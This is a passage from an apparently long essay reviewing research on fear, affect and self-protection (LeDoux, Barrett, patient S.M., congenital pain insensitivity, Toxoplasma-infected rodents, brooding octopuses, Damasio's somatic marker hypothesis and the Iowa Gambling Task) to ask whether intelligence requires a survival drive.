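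This work helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre, which LeDoux regards as a misunderstanding. He calls the pathway a defensive survival circuit and argues that it works without any feeling of fear. His best evidence comes from people. When an experimenter shows someone a threatening picture without the person noticing it, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but the person does not report being afraid, even when pressed. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their field of vision because of damage to the visual cortex, yet threats shown there still activate the amygdala and affect the body. Conversely, people with a damaged amygdala can sometimes still have emotional experiences. The patient known as S.M., for example, panics when she inhales carbon dioxide.

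LeDoux concludes that a threat has two separate effects. One pathway leads through the amygdala to freezing or flight, and another leads to the cortex, which assembles the conscious experience of fear. The fear normally comes with the flight but does not cause it. The brain builds the experience from memories of dangerous situations, what the person has learned about fear, and signals from the pounding heart and tense muscles.

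He supports this by pointing to how many things people fear. Someone stranded on a mountain may be afraid of starving or freezing to death. Others fear a diagnosis, a political crisis or losing their job. No inherited circuit could have evolved to detect all these dangers, so people must be interpreting their situation. If fear depends on understanding that one is in danger, a creature that understands death can fear it whatever the cause, which could help explain the general wish not to die.

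However, the experiments on unnoticed threats only partly support LeDoux's argument. They show that faint stimuli can produce small responses in the amygdala and the body when someone feels no fear. They do not show people fleeing a danger they haven't noticed, so conscious fear may still contribute to that kind of behaviour. The evidence from blindsight is also disputed. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, notes that a minority of researchers believe these patients have poor conscious vision rather than none, although he thinks strong evidence supports the majority view.

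Michael Fanselow, who also studies fear in rodents, has a different objection. He told Mobbs that feelings use energy, so evolution would have eliminated them if they never changed what an animal does. This assumes that selection could remove feelings on their own. They might instead be a by-product of brain processes that are useful for other reasons, just as blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, whether or not the colour is useful. Fanselow has a stronger argument when he complains that LeDoux gives too much weight to what people say about their feelings. A mouse can't report its feelings even if it has them, so the lack of a report isn't evidence that it has none.

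LeDoux thinks some animals probably have conscious experiences, but doubts that scientists can find out what these are like. His doubts rest partly on his theory of consciousness, in which a state becomes conscious only when the brain represents that state to itself. Birch explains the main difficulty for such theories with the example of someone who perceives a blue sky but represents herself as perceiving a red one. If she experiences blue, the second representation seems to make no difference. If she experiences red, the experience can be no more detailed than her concepts, yet people see far more colours than they have concepts for. This is a serious problem, but LeDoux could give up the theory and still maintain that the amygdala works unconsciously.

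In a review with the same title as LeDoux's book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, Lundh (2026) asks where feelings fit into LeDoux's account. LeDoux holds that a new realm of existence began with the arrival of nervous systems, but gives feelings no part in it. Lundh contrasts this with Damasio's view that nervous systems let animals feel the state of their bodies, as hunger, thirst and pain, and so regulate it better. Lundh suspects that LeDoux leaves feelings out because it is hard to know whether an animal has them. That would be a good reason to be careful about claiming that a jellyfish feels hungry, but not to conclude that it doesn't.

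If LeDoux is right, the survival drive should not be called an evolved emotion, because self-preservation is about as old as life and fear is a recent product of large brains. His view also supports the claim that the drive does not come from intelligence, since bacteria protect themselves without reasoning. But it means that emotion and intelligence are not opposites, because fear requires memory, concepts and a model of the situation, which are also part of intelligence.

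LeDoux told Mobbs that people can feel fear without some or all of the usual bodily responses, because the memory of earlier fears makes up for them. A conscious being without a defensive circuit might therefore fear for its life once it understood the danger. But the people LeDoux has in mind have a lifetime of ordinary fear to remember, and we can't tell from his account whether understanding alone would be enough.

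### Barrett: fear as a category

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further than LeDoux and doubts that the brain has an inherited circuit for fear of any kind. In the theory she set out for Mobbs, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and what the senses will detect next. It tracks the heart, lungs and other organs, which produces affect in the narrow sense of a general level of pleasantness and arousal. An emotion arises when the brain interprets what is happening by comparing it with similar past situations, so a racing heart might become fear on a dark path or excitement before a wedding.

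*Understanding Emotions* (Šimić, Tkalčić and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer that lends this some support. The experimenters told 185 men that the study was about a vitamin's effect on eyesight, then injected them with adrenaline or salt water. Some of the men who received adrenaline knew that the injection would make their hearts pound, while others had false information or none. Each man then sat in a room with an assistant who pretended to be another participant and acted cheerful or angry. The men who knew what to expect felt no particular emotion. Some of those who did not know became euphoric or angry, depending on how the assistant behaved. The same drug could thus contribute to opposite emotions. But only some of the men reacted this way, and the experiment did not involve danger, so it is weak evidence about fear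 of a predator.

Barrett also points out that frightened people and animals don't all behave the same way. People in danger sometimes laugh or even fall asleep. Research on movement suggests to her that different groups of neurons can produce the same action on different occasions. In her view, all these cases count as fear because of the purpose they serve, usually protection, and not because they share a particular response or circuit.

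Adolphs objects that some circuits are quite specific. In rodents, a circuit connecting the superior colliculus, a visual region of the midbrain, to the periaqueductal gray produces the response to predators overhead. Mice would use it when a dark disc expands above them. Fanselow objects that an animal that stopped to construct an interpretation of a hawk would be killed before it finished, so the response must be ready in advance.

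Barrett answers the second point by saying that the brain makes its guesses unconsciously and ahead of time, so they need not slow the animal down. Her answer to the first, that the parts of a circuit change with the situation, is less convincing for a response as regular as flight from an expanding disc. Fanselow accepts that even freezing varies. A freezing rat may crouch or lean against a wall, and it prefers corners and dark places. He ends by wondering whether his view and Barrett's differ so much.

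In Barrett's theory, animals inherit the regulation of the body and the affect that comes with it, while fear as people know it is partly learned. The premise still holds if it is about affect rather than emotion. But affect, as she defines it, is too general to be a survival drive by itself. A mouse that feels bad and agitated cannot tell from that feeling alone whether to look for food or run from a hawk. Its brain also has to use what it knows about the situation, so the drive depends on knowledge even if it does not depend on reasoning.

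### Adolphs and Anderson: emotion without feeling

Adolphs and the neurobiologist David Anderson define emotions by what they do. On this view, fear is whatever inner state makes an animal respond to a threat in ways that helped its ancestors survive. The state affects attention and memory as well as behaviour, and it need not be conscious. Adolphs told Mobbs that blind people and completely paralysed people can still be afraid, so fear can't be the same thing as perceiving a threat or acting on it. He also distinguishes fear from the conscious experience of fear, but takes no position on how they are related.

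Adolphs's evidence includes cells in the mouse's hypothalamus whose activity has the properties he uses to distinguish emotions from reflexes, such as continuing after the threat has gone. He takes this as an early sign that the hypothalamus plays a part in the emotion itself and does not merely pass on commands to the muscles. He expects fear to turn out to be perhaps a dozen states with different circuits. *The neural circuits of innate fear* supports this, concluding that different kinds of threat activate separate circuits.

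LeDoux replies that this misuses the word "fear". He complains that scientists who compared a circuit for freezing in flies with "fear" circuits in mammals invited journalists to conclude that flies feel afraid. Adolphs argues instead that the word should have the same meaning whether we apply it to ourselves, other people or animals. We know that we ourselves are afraid because we feel it, but we judge other people by their words and behaviour, and animals by their behaviour. He sees these as different ways of recognising the same state. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, a 2025 review of animals that become motionless when a predator seizes them, also uses "fear" for a state that scientists infer from its place between a threat and the animal's response. If the word applied only to felt fear, the hypothesis that fear causes this immobility would make no sense.

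This is partly a dispute about words, as LeDoux told Mobbs, although he thinks the choice of words affects what people conclude from the research. The factual question is whether the feeling helps to cause the behaviour. Panksepp thought it does, while LeDoux thinks it generally does not. A functional definition lets researchers study fear in mice without answering this question, which is useful in the laboratory but a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether mice suffer.

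The premise about affect is most plausible under this definition. A mouse that runs from a hawk is in a state of fear whether or not it feels anything, but a bacterium is not in such a state. It is harder to say whether an emotion must have evolved. If only the function matters, an engineer could build a state with the same function as fear, like the cost module that LeCun designed to register damage to a machine. But Adolphs identifies the function of fear by asking what made it useful in evolution. If that history is part of the definition, an engineered state could closely resemble fear without being fear. The choice between these readings might make little difference to the machine's behaviour.

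### What affect adds to reflex

All four theories include something between the threat and the response, though they use different names for it. A simple reflex, such as the eyelid closing when a puff of air hits the eye, has very little in between. Šimić and colleagues report a speculation that emotions began when an extra layer of nerve cells separated the trigger of a reflex from its response. This separation would have been useful to any animal with more than one need.

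Kay Tye, another of the scientists in the exchange, used the example of a deer that hears a twig snap while it is grazing. Suppose that the deer is also hungry. We can measure what it gains by eating and what it risks by staying in the same units, percentage points on its chance of surviving the winter. For a well-fed deer, ten more minutes of grazing might add 0.1 points. For a starving deer, they might add 2. On open ground, where a wolf could hardly hide, a snapping twig might mean a risk of 0.01 points. Next to thick brush, the risk might be 1 point, and with a wolf in plain view it might be 30. These figures are invented, but they show what the deer should do if it is to have the best chance of survival:

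| | Open ground (risk 0.01) | Thick brush (risk 1) | Wolf in view (risk 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed deer (gain 0.1) | keeps grazing | leaves | runs |
| Starving deer (gain 2) | keeps grazing | keeps grazing | runs |

No single reflex produces this pattern, because the same sound in the thick brush should make one deer leave and the other stay. A deer that ran from every snapping twig would miss meals it needed, and one that ate whenever it was hungry would keep eating in front of the wolf.

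The deer can weigh a mouthful of grass against the danger of a wolf without doing any arithmetic. Its hunger grows as its reserves shrink, and its fear grows with the signs of danger. If each can suppress the other, the stronger one decides what the deer does. Selection adjusts their relative strength, since deer that fear too little get eaten and deer that fear too much starve. Fanselow told Mobbs that such drives often inhibit each other, and that it is almost impossible to study a frightened rat by having it press a lever for food. Fear tends to override hunger because an animal can usually survive missing a meal.

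The second advantage is in learning. If the wolf attacks and misses, the deer may become afraid of the place where it happened. Because it has learned that the place is bad, rather than just a movement to repeat, it can respond in many ways, such as grazing elsewhere or raising its head more often. Panksepp thought that affects make such learning possible because they are the animal's rewards and punishments. *The neural circuits of innate fear* proposes that the brain has separate circuits for the immediate response to different threats but seems to use the same systems to form memories of them. A deer could then learn to avoid a place in much the same way whether it had smelled a wolf there or seen one.

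Fear can also lead to different responses. In Tye's example, a deer that does not know where the predator is may do best to freeze or hide. If the predator is at a middle distance and has probably seen it, the deer should run, and if the predator attacks, the deer should fight. But the options narrow as fear increases. Fanselow points out that rats behave flexibly when they expect a very weak shock and become less flexible as the shock gets stronger, and he treats this loss of flexibility as a sign of fear. Affect therefore gives an animal more options than a reflex would while the danger is distant, but leaves it few when there is no time to choose.

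A bacterium has a simple version of the common currency. Nutrients make CheA less active and poisons make it more active, so a cell that meets both at once responds to the balance between them. The deer's version is much richer, because the weight of each need changes with the state of its body and what it has learned. But the example doesn't show that the deer must feel its hunger or fear. Unfelt states that grew, faded, left memories and competed in the same way would lead to the same choices.

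Feeling may still serve a purpose. LeDoux told Mobbs that conscious fear can guide slow, deliberate planning, such as deciding not to walk home through the park next time. If he is right, people use conscious fear to plan ahead, but would still flinch and freeze without it. Panksepp would have answered that without feeling there would be no reward or punishment to learn from. No experiment supports one view and rules out the other.

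The premise therefore holds for mammals if an affect need not be felt. If it must be felt, the evidence is much weaker, and on LeDoux's theory the premise is false. If an unfelt state can serve the same function as fear, then showing that a mind that did not evolve has no feelings would not show that it has no drive to survive.

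## Cases in which self-protection and intelligence come apart

Brain damage and rare mutations can leave a person without one of the usual defences against danger, and some animals lose one through infection or at a certain stage of life. If their intelligence is unaffected, it does not depend on the missing defence. These cases are the most direct biological evidence on whether an intelligent being could do without a survival drive.

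### What a dissociation can prove

Neurologists speak of a dissociation when a patient loses one capacity and keeps another. If a man can no longer recognise faces after a stroke but reads as well as ever, his reading evidently does not depend on recognising faces. But both abilities might still draw on the same resource, with recognising faces needing more of it, just as a weak car battery may light the lamps but fail to start the engine. To rule this out, neurologists look for a patient with the opposite loss. In *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1995) confirmed that brain damage can stop people from recognising fear in a face while they still know whose face it is, or the other way round. They took this as support for the view that the two abilities rely partly on separate brain systems.

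Examples of self-protection without much intelligence are easy to find. Bacteria avoid poison with little or no intelligence, and people with severe dementia still flinch from a hot cup. It is difficult to find someone who has lost the survival drive but kept their intelligence.

Even a clear case would leave some doubt about whether intelligence can exist without a survival instinct. An adult who loses her fear and still reasons well may have needed fear as a child to learn. Intelligence tests may also miss some impairments. And if the survival drive is a set of drives, showing that intelligence can survive the loss of any one of them doesn't show that it could survive the loss of them all.

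### A woman who does not fear snakes

The best-known case is the patient S.M. A rare genetic disorder, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed nearly all of the amygdala on both sides of her brain. When she was 30, Adolphs and colleagues measured her verbal IQ at 86 and her non-verbal IQ at 90, both a little below the average of 100. She had finished high school, read and wrote fluently, and had no trouble with language.

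*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011) describes how Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten S.M. She had told them for years that she "hates" snakes and spiders and tries to avoid them, so they took her to an exotic pet shop. She held a snake for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they were not safe. She also reached for a tarantula, and the others had to stop her. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew to be dangerous, she said she was curious.

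At Halloween the researchers took S.M. to a haunted house in a former sanatorium with five women she had never met. She led the way round dark corners. When actors dressed as monsters jumped out, the other women screamed, but S.M. laughed or tried to talk to the actors, and she startled one by poking the actor in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout. Ten clips from frightening films also caused her little or no fear, though she said most people would find them scary. Other films made her laugh or cry out in disgust, so she still felt other emotions.

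S.M. has also faced more serious danger than she did in the shop and the haunted house, where she may have known she was safe. People have held her up with a knife and with a gun, a woman twice her size once attacked her, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account. She remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid, and she showed little urgency even when her life was in danger. For three months she also carried a small computer that prompted her at random times to rate her mood on 50 words. Across 156 entries, she consistently gave the lowest rating to only six of them: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed.

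Whether S.M.'s intelligence is intact depends on what "intelligence" means. In an IQ test, the examiner sets the goal. If intelligence also has to serve a person's own goals outside the test room, her visit to the pet shop is harder to judge. She knew that the snakes could bite, so if she wanted to avoid a bite, she failed to use what she knew. But if she cared more about finding out what a snake feels like, she used her knowledge well enough and only her goals were unusual. She spoke of curiosity, which fits the second reading. However, Feinstein and colleagues also report that she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations, so unusual goals are not her only problem.

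*Neuropsychological Correlates of Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (1990) reports that S.M. has normal general intellect and language but also has defects in visual memory, social behaviour and "executive control", which includes planning and restraint. Adolphs and colleagues mention poor decisions about personal and social matters. These problems need not come from her loss of fear. *Patient SM*, a web page that accompanies Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that the abnormalities in her brain extend to parts of the cortex closely connected to the amygdala.

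Not everyone with amygdala damage resembles S.M. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites a patient with amygdala damage who expressed a normal range of emotion, and monkeys that lost the amygdala at two weeks old and later grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys in social situations. Feinstein and colleagues would reply that some earlier patients had lost only part of the amygdala, often on one side. Whichever parts of her damaged brain are responsible, S.M. is still good evidence that a person can have nearly normal test scores and almost no fear of outside threats.

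### The same woman short of breath

Feinstein and his colleagues later exposed S.M. to a threat from inside her body. She took one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* cites the hypothesis that the gas triggers an alarm that evolved to detect suffocation.

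Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, reports that within seconds S.M. was groping for the mask and crying for help. After the researchers took it off, her body went rigid and her eyes were wide. She began to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand after about thirty seconds. She called the feeling "the number one, worst" she had ever had. Identical twins with the same disease, both of average intelligence, also panicked. All three women panicked again when they repeated the test, but ordinary air from the same apparatus did not bother them.

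University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with only three of 12 healthy participants. The researchers suggested that an intact amygdala may normally hold panic back. The sample is small for such a conclusion. If amygdala damage made no difference, all three patients would be among the six people who panicked about 4 per cent of the time by chance. Two of the patients were also identical twins, so they hardly count as separate observations. It is much more certain that people can panic without an amygdala than that they panic more easily without one.

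Many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up before they inhaled the gas, while the patients stayed calm until they had breathed it in. Feinstein's explanation is that sights and sounds have to pass through the amygdala to cause fear, while signals of suffocation can reach the brainstem and other regions without passing through it.

But carbon dioxide acts on the lungs, blood vessels and brain, so the experiment couldn't show which signals had caused the panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues therefore injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race. At the highest dose, 4 micrograms, one twin had a panic attack and the other became anxious. Four of 15 healthy women panicked at that dose. The twin who did not panic said she felt no breathlessness,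 though every healthy woman did. Neither twin noticed any change in her heartbeat or breathing at doses below 2 micrograms, whereas most healthy women noticed one from 0.5. The twins seem to be less sensitive to their own bodies than other people, but bodily sensations can still frighten them.

S.M. therefore has a survival drive. A knife does not frighten her, but lack of air frightened her enough that she tore at the mask. This fits the view that selection built separate defences against separate dangers. It also makes her a weaker example of intelligence without self-protection than her behaviour with the snakes in the pet shop would suggest.

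### People who feel no pain, and people who do not mind it

S.M. felt fear for part of her childhood but had not felt terror since adolescence. She may have needed that early fear to become intelligent. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain, so their intelligence cannot have depended on feeling it.

In 2006 the geneticists James Cox and Geoffrey Woods and their colleagues described six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. They had come across the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about the age of 14 after jumping off a roof. All six people in the study had injured their lips or tongue by biting them as small children, and most had had fractures or bone infections. Yet they could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. The cause was a mutation in a gene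 for a sodium channel, a pore that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals.

People with this mutation generally have normal intelligence. Another inherited condition, which prevents people from feeling pain or sweating, often comes with intellectual disability, but its mutation disrupts the growth of nerve cells more widely. The disability therefore doesn't show that children need pain to learn to think. If they did, the children from Pakistan should have had the same disability.

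Pain seems hard to replace as a way of learning caution. The older children in the study had worked out which events ought to hurt, and would act as if they were in pain after a tackle in a football match. An adult with the condition can check her feet for cuts and test her bath with a thermometer, but she has to remember to do so, which no two-year-old could. She also has to care whether she gets burnt. Other people will have taught her to care, and she has every other affect to help her, including fear of losing a foot. Her precautions show that intelligence can protect her in place of pain with the help of other drives, but we cannot tell from her case whether it could do so without any of them.

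In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people feel pain but do not mind it. They can say that a pinprick hurts, and where, but they don't pull the hand away and may even smile. Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues examined six such patients in 1988, all with damage to the insula, the body-sensing part of the cortex. The patients failed to react to painful stimuli or to threatening gestures, although they could see the gestures clearly.

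This reaction to gestures led the philosopher Colin Klein to argue that the patients have lost both the unpleasantness of pain and the concern for their bodies that makes pain matter. If he is right, asymbolia removes a broader part of the survival drive than any other condition described here, since it affects concern for the body and not just the response to one kind of danger. It would also mean that someone can recognize an injury and describe it accurately yet have no inclination to prevent it, as one would expect if knowledge supplies no goals. The patients show that a person can know about harm without wanting to avoid it. But they are poor evidence about how well someone reasons after losing that wish, because the strokes and injuries that cause asymbolia can also damage language and reasoning.

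### Rodents that approach cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can reproduce sexually only in cats, so it benefits when a cat eats an infected rat. Manuel Berdoy and his colleagues reported in 2000 that infected rats lose their aversion to the smell of cats. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors* describes the change as an attraction to cat urine. In 2007 Ajai Vyas and his colleagues found that infected rats could still smell normally, were as anxious as other rats, and learned equally well, whether or not the lesson involved danger. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) adds that infected rats react normally to the smell of other predators. The infection changed activity in the brain areas that rats need for their inborn defence against cats.

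Later experiments make it less certain that these rats had lost only their fear of cats. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* describes an arena with four compartments, which smelled of the mouse itself, a bobcat, a fox and a guinea pig. Infected mice left their own smell more readily than healthy mice did and spent more time with the fox and guinea pig odours. They showed no particular attraction to the bobcat odour, although they had been attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only odour in a simpler arena. An experimenter who tested only cat odour could therefore have mistaken a general loss of caution for a loss of the fear of cats.

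Mice with a different parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, also spend longer near the smell of a cat, even though this parasite doesn't need cats to reproduce, which again suggests a more general effect of infection. The effect can last. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion* that mice still lacked the aversion after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites. But it may also be fragile, since *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals* reports that a disturbance in the rats' surroundings reversed the effect, in experiments with seven to ten animals per group.

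The claim that infected rodents learn normally is also in doubt. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* lists impaired learning and slower reactions among the known effects of *Toxoplasma* on rodents, and *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* reports cognitive impairment in infected rats. Differences in parasite strain, dose and test may explain why the results disagree.

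Neither outcome is as useful to the argument about intelligence as the original story. If the infection removes only the fear of cats, the rat keeps its hunger, its thirst and its other fears. If it makes the rat less cautious in general, it removes more of the survival drive, but it also seems to harm learning in at least some animals. Besides, learning a maze shows only that a rat can learn, and intelligence in the human sense involves much more than that.

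### The octopus that stops eating

A female octopus guards her eggs after laying them, stops eating and dies around the time they hatch. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that the common octopus eats about 90 per cent less while brooding. Some captive females also bang into the sides of the tank, tear off pieces of their skin or eat the tips of their own arms, according to the University of Chicago's *Why motherhood sends octopuses death spiral*.

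In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky showed that this decline depends on the optic glands, which sit between the eyes and resemble the pituitary gland of land animals. When he removed them from female Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had already laid eggs, the females abandoned their eggs and began to eat again. *Signalling cocktail secures octopus mum’s fate* reports that they lived another 5.75 months, in a species that usually lives for about two years, and that some mated again. The mother's starvation is therefore not simply the result of old age or exhaustion.

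For decades nobody knew what the glands released. Yan Wang and Clifton Ragsdale studied females of a related species, the California two-spot octopus, and measured which genes were active in the glands during four phases of adult life: before mating, feeding while brooding, fasting, and final decline. Several groups of genes changed sharply in activity between phases, including ones for insulin, steroids and the small proteins that regulate feeding. Other tissues did not show the same changes. Wang and Ragsdale concluded in 2018 that the glands work through several signals, not the single "self-destruct" hormone that Wodinsky's result had suggested. Their later study of the chemicals, covered in Coral Magazine's *Octopus females mate and die in self cannibalistic death spiral* (2022), supports that conclusion. Popular Science's *Why octopus moms self destruct* lists three pathways that become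 more active in mated females. One makes the pregnancy hormones progesterone and pregnenolone, another makes components of bile acids, and a third makes a substance from which the body produces cholesterol.

The octopus is one of the cleverest invertebrates, but these studies do not establish that the starving mother is an intelligent animal without a survival drive. Wodinsky recorded feeding, brooding and survival, and Wang and Ragsdale studied behaviour and the chemistry of the glands. None of them tested whether a fasting mother can still learn or solve problems, or whether removing the glands changes how well she does so. There is some reason to doubt that she thinks as well as before. *Cephalopods as Predators* describes ageing cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, with degeneration in a part of the brain that controls hunting and with poorer attention to prey. *Cephalopods in neuroscience*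 proposes the effect of this decline on the brain as a subject for future research.

*Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus* reports that females that began to decline while caring for eggs kept caring for them, although they ate less and less. An animal can evidently lose interest in feeding herself without losing interest in everything else. An experimenter could find out how intelligent these females remain by testing fasting and feeding females in the same maze.

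### Losing one drive and losing them all

The subjects in these cases all kept other drives. S.M. wanted air, the children from Pakistan could feel hunger and fear, and infected rats still ate. Of the subjects who scored well on tests, a man known as Roger had the widest loss. In 1980, when he was 28, an infection destroyed his amygdala, his insula and much of the surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain. Nineteen years later his IQ was 106. His family say that he is always happy, and he shows little worry.

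But Roger has not lost his hunger. He eats until he is sick unless someone stops him. He also has diabetes, and he carefully avoids sweets and sugary drinks even though he can form almost no new memories. He learned to do this as a teenager, long before the infection, and it still protects him from a danger he doesn't seem to worry about. He lives in a care home, but anyone with such severe memory loss would need looking after, so this can't be blamed on a missing survival drive.

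A person with no hunger, thirst, pain, fear or air hunger would not live long unless others fed her and kept her from harm. This explains why no wild animal is like that, but it is little evidence about whether such a person could think. Someone whose kidneys fail will also die without treatment, but that doesn't mean her kidneys help her think. If a person without these drives depended on others, that would show only that her intelligence had not replaced the drives quickly or thoroughly enough to keep her alive.

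So intelligence, at least as IQ tests measure it, does not need fear of outside threats, and it can develop without pain. The evidence does not show that intelligence can exist without any protective affects, because no case comes close to a total loss of them. Patients with generally blunted affect do not settle the question either, because it is unclear how well they reason in daily life.

### People who die for others

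Some people give up their lives even though their protective drives are intact. In 1941, after a prisoner went missing from Auschwitz, the guards picked ten men to starve to death. One of them, Franciszek Gajowniczek, cried out for his wife and children. Maximilian Kolbe, a Franciscan friar, stepped forward and asked to take his place. The guards agreed, and killed Kolbe about two weeks later. Gajowniczek survived the camp and lived until 1995.

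Kolbe and S.M. both went towards a danger that other people would have avoided. S.M. approached the snake because nothing held her back. We have no reason to think that Kolbe had stopped feeling hunger or fear, but he seems to have overridden them to save another man's life. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the person would still approach the danger without a reason for the sacrifice. If the guards had chosen nobody that day, Kolbe would presumably have gone on trying to survive, whereas S.M. would reach for a snake without any such reason. Physical signs of fear may also reveal an override, as when a soldier shakes while crossing open ground to fetch a wounded friend.

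The brooding octopus is harder to classify because she may lose her appetite rather than override her hunger to stay with her eggs. Changes in genes that regulate feeding suggest this, as does the behaviour of females that take little food even when it is offered.

A survival drive pushes an intelligent person toward one course of action, but the person can understand where that course leads and take another. Kolbe, like the father who runs into a burning house, still had the drive, so he is not an example of intelligence without one. His choice also doesn't show that reason overrode feeling. He may have acted from pity for Gajowniczek or from love of God, and a critic could call either of these an affect that happened to be stronger than fear.

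## Whether reasoning needs feeling

S.M. had lost little except her fear of outside threats, and an examiner chose the problems on her intelligence tests. Antonio Damasio has argued that people who have lost a wider range of feelings can still pass such tests but can no longer run their own lives. This is the strongest empirical argument that intelligence and affect are inseparable. If a mind has to feel to decide, an intelligence without affect could do little more than answer other people's questions.

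### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's best-known example is a patient he calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties and had a family and a good job when surgeons removed a brain tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But he needed prompting to get ready for work, and once there he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and went bankrupt.

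Damasio looked for a fault in Elliot's reasoning and found none. In the laboratory, Elliot could list ways of handling an awkward social situation and predict what each would lead to. After one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. His feelings, however, had changed. When he looked at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said such things had once upset him but no longer did.

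Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, "somatic" meaning "of the body". *Descartes' Error* and *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without being aware of it, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Something good or bad happens, and the body reacts. Suppose a builder takes a woman's deposit and disappears. Her heart races and her stomach tightens.
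2. Her brain stores the connection between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Damasio thinks this happens in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.
3. Years later, another builder asks her for cash in advance, and the stored connection brings back the unpleasant state. Her body may react again, which Damasio calls the body loop. More often her brain imitates the reaction without involving the body, which he calls the as-if body loop.
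4. The unpleasant state marks the offer as a bad one. She drops it before she has compared any prices, and reasons only about the builders who remain.

On this account, feeling shortens the list of things to reason about, sometimes without the person noticing, but it does not replace reasoning. Someone who lost these markers would still know about builders, but she might compare them endlessly, as Elliot did with his documents, or hire one that anyone else would have avoided, as he did when he chose his business partner.

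### The Iowa Gambling Task

Nobody could rerun Elliot's life with his feelings restored, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa invented a card game to test the idea. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, as *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* explains. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ:

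| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore cost $25 a card on average, and a player who drew only from them would have lost the whole stake after 80 cards. But they look better at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the first loss in deck A on the third card and the only loss in deck B on the ninth.

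*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) reports the best-known experiment with the task, which compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Electrodes measured how much the players' hands sweated. The experimenters also interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask the players what they thought was going on.

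After a few losses, usually by the tenth card, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before they drew from A or B. They also began to avoid those decks before they could say why. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by the eightieth seven of the ten could explain which decks were better. The patients did not sweat before a risky draw, and they kept choosing the losing decks. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that without help from such signals, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

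The most interesting result for whether reasoning can be separated from feeling is that some patients knew which decks were bad and still chose from them. They resemble people with pain asymbolia, who can describe an injury without minding it. But these patients had no trouble choosing a card, so the experiment is relevant to whether people decide well without these signals and does not support the stronger claim that they cannot decide at all.

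### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group had underestimated how much healthy players know because it asked such open-ended questions. Players who are asked what is going on may keep half-formed ideas to themselves. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay, and say which one they would pick if they had to stick with it. Players who were choosing well could nearly always give a good reason for their choices. They also named the right decks more reliably than they chose them.

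Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured sweating. They added that the hypothesis requires only that the signals help people decide, not that they come before knowledge. This is a fair reading of Damasio's theory, but it gives up the most striking part of the 1997 paper's result, which is stated in its title.

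The order of the cards suggests a different explanation of the patients' behaviour. Decks A and B look best at the start, so players have to form a preference and then abandon it. In 2005, when Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved the heavy losses to the beginning of the decks, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay, rather than a general lack of warnings.

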